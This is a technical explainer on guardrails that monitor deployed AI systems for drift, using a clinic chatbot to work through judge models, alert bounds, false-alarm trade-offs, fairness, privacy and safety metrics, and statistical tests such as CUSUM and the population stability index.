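# Built-in AI guardrails that detect drift and alert the developer

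## How a guardrail that reports drift works

A guardrail is a check, inside an AI system or around it, that compares the system's inputs, outputs or internal state with a stated rule and can block, log or report violations. Some guardrails keep measuring a system while it is in use and alert the developer when a measure leaves its permitted range. The measure might be the accuracy of a hospital's risk score, or the share of a chatbot's replies that disclose personal data. These guardrails aim to catch drift, which is a lasting change after release in the data the system receives, in which answers are correct, or in the system's own behaviour. Tests before release cannot catch such changes. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, point out that these tests mostly take place in controlled settings,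 whereas a released system receives inputs nobody planned for and may answer the same input differently at different times.

### One day at a clinic

Suppose a clinic's website has an assistant, a language model that answers patients' questions about appointments, medicines and symptoms. It sends about 2,000 replies a day. The clinic has a list of things that replies must contain. For example, a reply about chest pain must include the advice to call an ambulance if the pain gets worse. A second language model, which researchers call a judge, grades every reply against the list. In a reference month, when nurses also read the replies, about 2% failed, which gives a baseline of 40 failures a day. The monitor, the part of the guardrail that does the measuring, sends an alert when failures reach a set value, called the bound. The developer chose a bound of 60 failures in a day.

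The system starts by logging the text of each exchange along with other data, including the model version. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls for a running comparison of inputs with a baseline, an approval record for every change to the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a patient's question), and a way to detect when the vendor has switched model versions.

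The guardrail then measures the assistant's replies, which are harder to check than the output of older medical software. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) contrasts systems that write text with a surgical risk calculator built from the records of 1,414,006 patients. Those records show who died or had a complication, so anyone can compare a prediction with what happened. A paragraph about chest pain has no single correct version to compare it with. The guardrail therefore uses the judge's verdict as a proxy, and nurses supply labels (verified human judgements) for a small random sample. On this Tuesday the judge fails 66 replies.

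The count of 66 is over the bound, so the developer gets an alert. Whether the alert is meaningful depends on how much the count varies when nothing has changed. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) uses the variation in outputs under repeated, identical prompts as the baseline needed to tell an effect from noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, turns this idea into a null test, which compares two samples from one unchanged model and measures the apparent drift between them.

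The developer reads the failed replies. Most leave out the ambulance advice, and the log shows that the vendor updated the model overnight under the same name. The update looks like the cause, but the judge is also a language model and could have changed instead. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest having the judge rescore a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases, since a shift in those scores would suggest that the judge had changed. They cite an audit of three commercial note-writing systems in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Other causes would not appear in any version log. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out an oversight process for clinical systems, mentions interfaces that are easy to misuse and staff with too much work or too little training.

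If the judge is sound, the developer can roll back to the earlier version, assuming the vendor still offers it. If the world has changed and the old version would do no better, retraining the model or rewriting its prompt makes more sense. If the 66 was only a random dip, the developer dismisses the alert. Responding is easier with a plan, but participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues complained that it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

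### Judging one reply, and following two thousand

The clinic could also use the judge's verdicts to hold back each failed reply until a nurse has looked at it. People call this a guardrail too, but it differs from detecting drift because it needs a verdict on only one reply at a time. Detecting drift requires a statistic over many replies, such as 66 failures where 40 are usual, and does not single out any particular reply.

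One specification can include both checks on single cases and measures tracked over time. *Policy Cards* (2025) gives the example of an AI agent that sorts patients by urgency. Its detectors flag any case in which the agent's confidence is below 0.8 or a vital sign is missing. The clinic also tracks two figures over 30 days: the median wait before a clinician takes over a case, with a target of 15 minutes, and the share of escalations that clinicians later find warranted, with a target of 0.9.

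A system can drift while every reply passes its check. Suppose the assistant told one patient in ten with a sore throat to come in during January, and three in ten during March. Each reply is defensible on its own, but together they fill the waiting room. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, a 2025 post by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues from the AI company Anthropic, describes the same problem with misuse. A single request to click a button on a web page looks the same whether the user is testing software or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers.

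Checks also miss faults. A judge cannot apply a requirement that is not on its list, and it may overlook an omission even when the requirement is listed. Abou Mrad and colleagues report a test of eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one complete and the other missing a single fact. The judges did only slightly better than chance at telling which was which. If the clinic's judge is that weak on omissions, the missing ambulance advice might never have been included in the count of 66, and only the nurses' random sample would have caught it.

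An average can hold steady while one group of patients gets worse answers, as Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn about predictive models in medicine in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. Similarly, Kaplan trained language models on harmful advice and found that the resulting change was concentrated in particular kinds of behaviour, so one overall score would have missed it. A higher block rate also doesn't prove that a system has got worse, because users may have begun to ask different things. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guardrail that logs every decision, uses allow and block rates to select cases for investigation. It does not treat them as error rates, which would require labels.

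Drift monitoring and output filtering developed separately. Drift monitoring goes back to the control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1920s, according to IEEE's *Control charts*. The chart plots a measurement over time, with limits three standard deviations above and below its average, and a point outside those limits prompts an investigation. Machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to data streams, using a model's error rate as the measurement. According to *Automatic Learning to Detect Concept Drift* (2021), the Drift Detection Method of 2004 was the first to define warning and drift levels. ADWIN, from 2007, compares two stretches of recent data and adjusts their length automatically. Filters for language models came later and have more to do with content moderation and security. *guardscope* (2026) lists several, including NeMo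 Guardrails, a toolkit for writing checks on inputs and outputs; Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe; and Presidio, which finds and redacts sensitive data. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that rule-based output filters ignore distributions, so they can miss a slow growth in risk. The paper is promoting its own monitor, but the objection seems fair, because a filter that checks each reply separately has no earlier replies to compare it with.

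### Three ways for the assistant to go wrong

Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs. For example, when a clinic opens a children's ward, parents start asking its AI assistant about doses for infants. The right answer to each question hasn't changed, but the assistant now gets many questions that were rare in its tests.

Concept drift is a change in which output is correct for a given input. For example, the clinic's laboratory may stop requiring patients to fast before a cholesterol test. Patients still ask whether they may eat breakfast, and the assistant still says no, which is now wrong. A monitor that watches only the questions will not detect the problem, because the questions have not changed. If nobody has updated the judge's list, the judge will also pass the wrong answer.

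The vendor's overnight update caused behavioural drift, a change in what the system outputs for the same kind of input. The system now replies differently to patients who ask about chest pain, although their questions and the correct advice are the same as on Monday.

If $X$ is the question and $Y$ is the right answer, data drift changes $P(X)$ and concept drift changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Behavioural drift changes the system's own mapping from questions to replies, and can leave both distributions unchanged. Papers use these terms differently. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) uses "concept drift" for any unforeseeable change in $X$ and $Y$ taken together, then splits it into virtual drift (the inputs) and real drift (the right answers). It also excludes predictable cycles, such as hot summers and cold winters, whereas Dolin and colleagues count the seasonal rise and fall of flu as a shift.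 This difference matters in practice for the clinic. If the baseline comes from July, the monitor will probably raise an alert every December, when patients ask about fever, and the remedy is a better baseline.

Drift is not always harmful. The questions parents ask, for example, may be easy for the model to answer. Dolin and colleagues therefore propose testing in stages. The first stage checks whether the data have changed. If they have, the second checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance fixed beforehand, and if it has, the third looks for the patients affected. This order has a drawback for a language model, because an update by the vendor can make the replies worse without any change in the data. The clinic would therefore want to measure the replies whether or not the questions look different.

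### Where the monitor sits

A monitor can be built into the model. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A small classifier called a probe can read them. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that scores, token by token, whether the user's request looks harmful, whether the reply is becoming unsafe, and whether the model is making things up. It adds less than 0.5% to the work of serving the model because it reuses numbers the model has already computed. An uncertainty layer, which estimates how unsure the model is, also goes inside the model. Internal readings can show a change that isn't visible in the model's answers, as Kaplan found with a model that reasons before it answers. But only someone who runs the model can install a probe. Ant Group released versions for 29 open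 models, which the clinic could use if it ran one of those models, but not if it rents a closed model over the internet.

The clinic can always put filters around the model, since it controls the application that passes questions in and replies out. A filter has access to the text of the exchange, and sometimes to the documents or tools that the model used. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, sorts such checks by ambition: searching for forbidden words or patterns, enforcing rules about content or the order of events, and predicting a violation before it occurs. Checks on outputs can stop attacks that looked harmless in the prompt, but *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they take more time and computing power than checks on inputs, because they must wait for the model's reply and process more data.

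The third place for a monitor is over the logs, after the event. This is too late to stop a reply, but the monitor can cover months and thousands of patients. Sumers and colleagues had a language model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, hundreds at a time, to reveal patterns across one user's requests. The system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions had not specifically listed. Anyone who holds the logs can do this, but usually no one holds all of them. The vendor knows when its model changed, while the clinic knows what happened to the patient. Rao and colleagues describe scattered logging and legal limits on sharing logs that contain personal data.

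### False alarms, missed drift and delay

Three figures describe how well a monitor works. The false-alarm rate is the share of checks that raise an alert even though nothing relevant has changed. The detection rate is the share of real violations or drifts that the monitor reports. Detection delay is the time, or number of cases, between the start of drift and the alert.

Setting the bound high enough to make false alarms rare also delays the detection of real drift, as the clinic's numbers show. These figures assume that replies fail independently. At the baseline rate of 2%, the daily count reaches 60 by chance on about one day in 600, so the developer would see a false alarm less than once a year. If the true rate rises to 2.5%, or 50 failures a day, the count has only about a 9% chance of reaching 60 on any one day. The average wait for an alert is then about 11 days, during which about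 110 more patients than usual get a faulty reply, and the monitor has about an even chance of catching the change within a week. Lowering the bound to 50 would cut the average wait to two days and make detection within a week almost certain, but it would also produce a false alarm about twice a month.

A monitor can detect smaller changes from the same data if it combines evidence over time. Ten days in a row with 52 failures would never trip the bound of 60, though such a run is very unlikely at the baseline rate. The cumulative-sum procedure, or CUSUM, keeps a running total that rises when an observation fits the changed state better than the normal one, falls when it doesn't, and never drops below zero. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) applies it to simulated data whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too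 little to notice by eye. With the threshold at 2, the alarm came 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have caught the change sooner, but it had already caused a false alarm at observation 112, so CUSUM still involves a trade-off between fast detection and false alarms.

Scarce labels lengthen the delay before an alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tested monitors on a question-answering model with few human labels. The model's risk passed the allowed level at step 280. A monitor that supplemented the human labels with ones from another language model raised the alarm at about step 500, and a comparison method did so at about step 530. The false-alarm rate stayed below its target throughout, but the model ran above the allowed risk for more than 200 steps before either alarm.

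Shewhart faced the same choice when he set his limits at three standard deviations. According to *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, he thought the right limits depended largely on the cost of looking for a cause that isn't there. At the clinic, such searches take a few hours of the developer's time twice a month. Looser limits would avoid them, but for nine more days patients who should call an ambulance wouldn't be told to.

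## Setting measures and bounds for bias, privacy, accuracy and safety

The clinic's monitor tracks only the number of replies that fail the judge's list. Bias or a privacy leak could get much worse without changing that number, so a developer who wants alerts about them needs separate measures, each with its own bound. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of its AI risk playbook, tells developers to define acceptable limits for a system's performance and to plan corrections, but gives no figures. Pittman's *Effective Continuous Quantitative Measures for End-to-End AI Guardrails* lists dozens of measures, with a study to consult for each, but also gives no bounds and finds little consensus on what a quantitative guardrail is. Practitioners complain of the same gap.

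### Bias

Suppose the clinic wants to know whether its assistant treats Spanish-speaking patients as it treats English-speaking ones. The simplest measure is the gap in selection rates, where "selection" means any favourable outcome, such as an invitation to come in the same day:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{invited} \mid \text{group } A) - P(\text{invited} \mid \text{group } B)$$

Researchers call this the statistical parity difference, or demographic parity. Some tools instead divide one rate by the other and report the result as disparate impact. Both versions need only the decisions and each patient's group, so the clinic can compute them the same day if it records patients' languages. Neither measures whether the decisions were right. If the Spanish-speaking patients who write in are sicker on average, equal invitation rates would mean more of them go without an appointment they need.

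Gaps in error rates deal with that problem. Equal opportunity compares selection rates only among people who merited the favourable outcome. In the lending example of Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, these are the applicants who would repay. Equalized odds also compares the people who did not merit it. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, a stress test of audit methods on synthetic patients, compute it as

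$$\text{EOD} = \max\left(|\text{TPR}_A - \text{TPR}_B|,\ |\text{FPR}_A - \text{FPR}_B|\right)$$

where TPR is the share of sick patients whom the model flags and FPR is the share of healthy patients whom it flags. Both rates need labels, and labels can be missing for exactly the people who lost out, since a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

Calibration by group applies to models that output a probability. Among the patients in a group to whom the model gives a 30% risk, about 30% should fall ill. The usual summary sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the mismatch:

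$$\text{ECE}_a = \sum_m \frac{n_{m,a}}{n_a}\,\left|\bar{y}_{m,a} - \bar{p}_{m,a}\right|$$

Here $n_{m,a}$ is the number of patients from group $a$ in bin $m$, $n_a$ is the size of the group, $\bar{y}$ is the share who fell ill and $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction. An average can hide one bad bin. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic data, the worst bin was off by 34 points on average, about five times the ECE. Some of that error is probably noise, because the median group had 308 patients, or about 30 per bin.

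Calibration can improve while the gap in error rates between groups widens. When Roy and colleagues recalibrated the model separately for each group, calibration improved in 33 of 48 runs, but the error-rate gap shrank in only 19 and grew in 28. They recommend choosing the measure by the decision it serves. A sepsis alarm should be judged by the gap in missed cases, because delayed treatment can be fatal. A risk-of-death score should be judged by calibration if doctors treat it as a probability when they talk to families.

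Whichever measure the clinic picks, bias usually shows only over many cases. If the assistant invites one patient in and tells another to wait, the two may simply have had different symptoms. A developer can resubmit one question with only the language changed, but that is a staged test, and live traffic rarely contains such pairs. The monitor has to compare rates, and rates are noisy. Say 200 patients from each group ask each week whether they should come in, and the assistant invites half of them. The standard error of the gap is then

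$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points. With a bound of 5 points in either direction, noise alone would trigger an alert about one week in three. Pooling four weeks halves the standard error and cuts false alarms to about one check in 20. Even so, the clinic would need about 1,570 patients per group, or eight weeks of traffic, for an 80% chance of detecting a real 5-point gap with a two-sided 5% test.

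Detecting a gap in error rates between groups takes even more people, because only sick patients count towards the true-positive rate. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, the chance of detecting a 5-point gap was 9% with 500 people per group and 73% with 8,000.

A fixed bound takes no account of any of this. As Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, point out, it treats a group of ten people like a group of 10,000. They would flag a group only if the confidence interval around its gap excludes zero:

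$$\widehat{\text{gap}} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in the whole sample and $\sigma$ depends on the rates and sizes of the groups. For small groups they replace this formula with a Bayesian simulation. They also work out how small is too small. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six refusals before the test can call it disadvantaged. If the system refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, every one of them refused.

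A group that passes such a test may still be disadvantaged. In an experiment described in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), the method certified a planted 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and in about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends calling an uncertified group "unresolved" and looking at other evidence, such as which features the system uses. In very large groups, by contrast, a gap of a fraction of a point can be statistically significant. A monitor could avoid flagging such small gaps by alerting only when the whole interval lies beyond a gap the clinic has decided it can tolerate.

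### Fairness monitors that update after every decision

Henzinger and colleagues built monitors that update after every decision, so the clinic does not have to wait for the end of the week. Each update gives a range likely to contain the true gap between groups. For a bank, the method pairs the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on. A pair scores 1 if only A's applicant got the loan, −1 if only B's did, and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates the gap in approval rates, and a standard inequality gives the range around it.

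For a single rate, such as one group's approvals, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give the distance from the estimate to either end of the range as

$$\varepsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

after $t$ decisions, where $\delta$ is the chance of error the developer accepts. With $\delta$ at 5%, the distance is 9.6 points after 200 decisions and 1.4 points after 10,000. That guarantee covers a single look. If the range has to stay correct at every look, their other formula widens it to about 20 points after 200 decisions and 3 points after 10,000.

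Each update took only 13 to 54 microseconds in simulations of a bank and a college, but the amount of data needed can be a much bigger obstacle than computation. In a second lending simulation, Henzinger and colleagues hid most of the bank's state from the monitor, including applicants' credit scores. After about 700 million observations, the range still covered every possible value. They estimate that narrowing the range for the gap in approval rates to 10 points either way would take about a trillion observations. Much of this is due to a very cautious assumption about how long the system's past continues to affect it. In a smaller example, replacing a cautious figure of 205 steps with the accurate one of about 7 narrowed the range considerably.

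The guarantee also assumes that the bank's behaviour doesn't change, which is a more basic problem for detecting drift. An average over the whole history dilutes recent changes, so after 50 fair weeks, two weeks with a 10-point gap would move it by only 0.4 points. Cano and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how a system changes, a monitor can report the outcomes so far but cannot guarantee anything about the long run, because the system might behave one way for a million decisions and then switch. They also describe a monitor for the current rate, but it requires knowing how much each outcome shifts that rate, which a developer watching for drift seldom knows. The practical alternative is to measure only recent decisions, but the smaller sample makes the result noisier.

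### Privacy

The obvious measure of privacy is the leak rate, the share of checked replies that disclose personal data they shouldn't. At the clinic, repeating a patient's own phone number back to them is harmless, while giving them another patient's number is a leak. Nobody can read 2,000 replies a day, so a detector, usually a program that searches for names, numbers and addresses, does the counting. The share of replies it flags is

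$$q = r\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

where $\pi$ is the true leak rate, $r$ is the detector's detection rate and $f$ is the share of clean replies it flags by mistake. Suppose the detector catches 80% of leaks and wrongly flags 0.5% of clean replies, and the assistant leaks in 0.1% of replies. On a typical day it flags between 11 and 12 replies, of which about ten are clean. If leaks doubled, the count would rise by fewer than two a day, and the monitor could easily take that for noise.

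The clinic therefore needs to know $r$ and $f$ as well as $q$. Staff can estimate $f$ by reading flagged replies. To estimate $r$, the developer can plant invented patient records in test replies and count how many the detector finds, although real leaks may be harder to spot. For example, "the pregnant dentist in your village" identifies someone without a name or number. Pittman lists other privacy measures, including data anonymisation and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect a result. Both describe how a developer handled the data, and neither counts leaks in replies.

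A system may still leak private data when a check of its replies finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is $p$, the chance of finding no leaks in $n$ replies is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper limit of $p \approx 3/n$ at 95% confidence. If a check of 3,000 replies finds no leaks, the true rate could still be near 0.1%, or about two leaks a day at 2,000 replies a day. If the detector misses a fifth of leaks, the limit rises to 0.125%. Ruling out a rate of 0.01% would take 30,000 replies without a leak, even with a perfect detector.

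### Accuracy

When each case has a right answer, the basic measure is the error rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of labelled cases. Its weakness is that developers must wait for the labels. IBM's *Evaluation metrics*, which documents the company's watsonx.governance monitoring product, describes a proxy called model quality drift. It compares an estimate of current accuracy with accuracy in training, so it is only as reliable as that estimate. An error rate also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong dose counts the same as wrong opening hours.

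For models that output probabilities, the ECE formula above measures overall calibration when all patients are put in one group. A perfectly calibrated model can still be no help in deciding whom to treat, for example if 20% of patients have a disease and the model gives every patient a 20% risk. Chatbots usually don't give a probability, so the clinic would first have to get one from the model.

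With an assistant that answers from documents, the clinic can also measure the share of unsupported statements:

$$\text{unsupported share} = \frac{\text{statements the source text does not support}}{\text{all statements checked}}$$

Measuring whether a reply is supported by its sources requires the passages the assistant consulted and a person or judge model to compare them with the reply. This takes less work than measuring an error rate because no one has to know the right answer, but it cannot detect errors in the source. If the clinic's leaflet still has outdated advice to fast before a cholesterol test, a reply that repeats it counts as fully supported. A reply about chest pain that repeats the leaflet accurately but leaves out the advice to call an ambulance also counts as fully supported.

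Older text measures are less suitable. IBM's *Run-time Monitoring*, a guide to guardrails and continuous monitoring, includes ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a reply shares with a reference text. ROUGE can therefore give a high score to "do not take ibuprofen" when the reference text is "take ibuprofen".

### Health and safety

For harm to patients, the clinic could measure the rate of dangerous advice, meaning dangerous replies divided by all labelled replies. It could also measure missed crises:

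$$\text{missed-crisis rate} = \frac{\text{real crises in which the assistant gave no urgent advice}}{\text{all real crises}}$$

The missed-diagnosis rate has the same form, with sick patients in the denominator, and equals one minus the true-positive rate.

The denominator, the total number of crises, is hard to count because it includes those that nobody noticed. If one reply in 500 concerned a real emergency, a random sample of 200 replies would have only about a one-in-three chance of including any. Nurses could instead read every exchange that mentions chest pain, breathlessness or self-harm, plus a random sample of the rest to find emergencies that those keywords miss. To check diagnoses, the clinic would have to follow up with patients, perhaps for months.

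A system can also easily achieve a low missed-crisis rate by sending everyone to hospital, so Roy and colleagues recommend that sepsis monitors compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate. A count of dangerous replies ignores severity, so one fatal dose counts the same as one bad recommendation about a sprained ankle. Some harms therefore warrant an investigation after a single case, whatever the rate.

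Rare harms also need very large samples. To distinguish a rate $p_1$ from a baseline $p_0$, with a one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of success, the clinic needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

labelled replies. If dangerous advice doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, $n$ is about 8,000. In a sample of that size, the clinic would expect 8 dangerous replies at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alert at 13 would catch the change about 80% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of about 6% because counts come in whole numbers. Nurses who label 200 replies a week would take 40 weeks to get there. Over those weeks, the assistant would send about 560 more dangerous replies than it would have at the old rate.

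The table applies these calculations to the clinic. The accuracy row uses the same formula as the safety row.

| Area | Measure | Data | Bound or comparison | What the clinic can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Gap in same-day invitations between language groups | 200 patients per group per week | 5 points | Noise alone crosses the bound about one week in three |
| Privacy | Replies that disclose another person's data | 3,000 checked replies, no leaks found | Zero leaks | The true rate could still be near 0.1%, or two a day |
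| Accuracy | Replies with an unsupported statement | About 400 labelled replies | 4%, against a baseline of 2% | An 80% chance of detecting the change after two weeks of labelling |
| Safety | Replies with dangerous advice | About 8,000 labelled replies | 0.2%, against a baseline of 0.1% | An 80% chance of detecting the change after 40 weeks of labelling |

A judge model could grade 8,000 replies in four days, but the clinic would then be measuring the judge's verdicts, including its mistakes. If the judge wrongly failed even 1% of safe replies, those false verdicts would outnumber the dangerous replies by ten to one at the baseline rate.

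### Four ways to set a bound

A bound can come from a legal or clinical limit. The best-known for bias is the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Software vendors have adopted it well beyond hiring. DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness reference* gives 0.8 as the default threshold. In its example, a model selects 60 of 70 men and 5 of 30 women, a ratio of about 0.19, which fails. IBM's *Applying fairness testing to AutoAI experiments* describes a pre-release test that has the same default and also counts a ratio above 1.25 as bias.

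DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring* adds a second default for live monitoring. A deployment becomes "At Risk" when more than one protected feature is below the bound, and "Failing" when more than two are. Taken literally, a model that falls below 0.8 on gender alone triggers neither notification until someone changes the setting. IBM's *Configuring fairness evaluations* has users set their own bounds and minimum sample sizes. For privacy, accuracy and safety, IBM's guide to run-time monitoring specifies whether many limits are upper or lower, such as an upper limit for personal data and a lower one for faithfulness to the source, but gives no default values.

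A borrowed limit may not suit the measure. Suppose 98% of replies to English-speaking patients and 94% of replies to Spanish-speaking patients are safe. The ratio is 0.96, above the limit of 0.8, even though Spanish-speaking patients get unsafe replies three times as often. Sample size also matters. With 200 patients per group and equal invitation rates of 50%, noise pushes the ratio below 0.8 about one week in 40, which is tolerable. But if the true rates are 50% and 40%, exactly at the limit, the monitor raises an alert in only about half the weeks.

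A margin from the baseline is easier to fit to a particular system. The clinic might allow failures to rise from 2% to 3%. This fails if the reference month was already bad, because the existing fault then falls within the bound. It also fails if the developer keeps moving the baseline. If the baseline is reset every month and the tolerance is half a percentage point, the failure rate could climb from 2% to 8% in a year without an alert.

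Another option is to set the bound at a quantile of past variation, such as a value that only 1% of past days exceeded. This adapts to the noise in the measure but needs a long and stable history. Thirty days are too few to estimate that 1% value, and a bound at the highest of those 30 days will produce a false alarm about once a month. Bounds based on the spread of past values have similar problems. Roy and colleagues ran a CUSUM monitor on the error-rate gap between insurance groups and set its bound at six times the standard deviation over eight baseline windows, with a fixed minimum. The monitor detected 40 of 48 planted changes. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three simulated populations, and seven of the eight misses came from another, which had the noisiest baseline and therefore the highest bounds. The data were synthetic and covered only three populations, but the result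 supports recalibrating a bound before using it on different patients. Bounds based on past variation also measure only how unusual a day is, so they can flag harmless changes and miss harm that occurs on ordinary days.

The last approach is to compare the time spent on false alarms with the harm that earlier detection prevents. In the earlier example, lowering the bound from 60 failures a day to 50 caused about two false alarms a month and caught a rise to 50 failures a day nine days sooner. At three hours per false alarm, the lower bound takes 72 hours of the developer's time a year. Each time such a drift occurs, the lower bound spares patients about 90 faulty replies. If that happens once a year, the lower bound is worth having as long as preventing one faulty reply justifies 48 minutes of the developer's time. If it happens once in five years, preventing each faulty reply takes four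 hours. The clinic probably doesn't know how often its assistant will drift, and keeping the higher bound saves the developer time while patients receive the extra faulty replies.

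## What statistical theory can promise

A bank that approves a loan today may wait a year to learn whether the borrower defaults. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that the bank can meanwhile check whether current applicants still resemble the people whose records were used to build the model. Many drift monitors work this way, comparing recent data with a baseline and estimating how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed. The comparison needs no labels, and theory gives its false-alarm rate in advance if the data meet certain assumptions, though data from deployed systems often don't.

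### The population stability index

The banks' usual measure is the population stability index, or PSI. The developer sorts the baseline and the current data into the same bins, often ten of them, and computes

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i} (q_i - p_i)\,\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the baseline in bin $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of the current data. A bin whose share stays the same adds nothing. Any change, up or down, adds a positive amount.

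Suppose patients' questions to the clinic's assistant fall evenly into ten topics, one of which is doses for infants. After the children's ward opens, that topic grows from 10% of questions to 20%, and the other nine shrink to about 8.9% each. PSI is then 0.081. The infant topic contributes 0.069 of that, so the developer can see where the change is.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual bounds for PSI to Lewis, who named the index in 1994. A bank need do nothing below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild the model above 0.25. By that standard, the clinic can ignore the PSI of 0.081 that results when infant questions rise from 200 a day to 400. Potgieter and colleagues call the bounds arbitrary because the same values apply at every sample size. In a portfolio of fewer than 100 borrowers, a single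 borrower can push PSI over a bound, while a large shift among a million borrowers can stay under it.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a doctoral thesis, set out to replace these rules of thumb with error rates. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, credits the resulting formula to a later paper by Yurdakul and Naranjo. If nothing has changed, then approximately

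$$\text{PSI} \sim \left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{m}\right)\chi^2_{B-1}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the sizes of the two samples and $B$ is the number of bins. The symbol $\chi^2_{B-1}$ stands for a chi-squared variable, the sum of $B-1$ squared draws from a standard bell curve. With ten bins its average is 9, so two samples of 100 cases from an unchanged population have an average PSI of $0.02 \times 9 = 0.18$. A developer who set the bound at 0.2 would be sitting just above the noise.

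| Cases in each sample | Average PSI without drift | Chance of exceeding 0.2 without drift | Bound for a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 35% | 0.338 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 2% | 0.169 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | Practically zero | 0.034 |

The baseline is also a sample, and ignoring its sampling error causes many more false alarms. Ba considers a developer who treats the baseline shares as exact when they come from a sample no bigger than the current one. With five categories, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate then has a rate of about 32%.

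A bound that ignores sample size also does badly at detection. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, simulated a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in a bell-shaped variable. With bounds from the chi-squared formula, PSI detected the shift 32% of the time with 200 cases in each sample and 96% of the time with 1,000. The conventional bound of 0.10 would miss this shift more often as the samples grew, because the true PSI is at most 0.0625 and the measured value would settle below 0.10 as the noise shrank.

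The formula needs enough cases in every bin. Karasan and Hekimoğlu ask for at least five expected cases per bin and recommend 400 or more in each sample, so the figures for 100 cases are rough. PSI also can't be calculated when a bin is empty, because the logarithm is undefined. In one set of simulations in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, software chose the bins automatically and only 4 of 1,800 comparisons produced a PSI. To avoid this, the paper adds a tiny amount to each share inside the logarithm.

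Independence is harder to arrange. If each patient sends five messages on the same topic, 1,000 messages hold no more information about topics than 200 messages from separate patients. PSI is then five times as noisy as the formula predicts, and the bound of 0.034 would give a false alarm about 95% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The clinic could avoid this by counting patients instead of messages, if it can tell which messages come from the same person.

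Very large samples bring a different problem, since almost any change becomes statistically significant. If the clinic compares one day's 2,000 questions with a baseline month of 60,000, the 5% bound is about 0.009, and the ordinary difference between a Monday and a Sunday might exceed it. Potgieter and colleagues would let the developer say first how far each category's share may move, for example by two percentage points. Their statistic,

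$$\text{PRS} = \sum_i \frac{(q_i - p_i)^2}{p_i},$$

raises an alert only when it is larger than chance would plausibly produce in a population still within that tolerance. This seems to me the right question to ask of a big sample, though someone still has to pick the tolerance.

These bounds don't measure harm. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. If a new lender enters the market and checks everyone's record, each customer gains an enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. PSI would rise just as it would if riskier people had started to apply. The higher risk scores would be wrong in the first case and right in the second, so a person has to find out what caused the rise.

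### Kolmogorov–Smirnov and maximum mean discrepancy

PSI pays no attention to the order of the bins. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does, and for a continuous quantity such as age it needs no bins. For every value $x$ it takes the share of cases at or below $x$ in each sample, then reports the widest gap:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{now}}(x) - F_{\text{baseline}}(x)\right|$$

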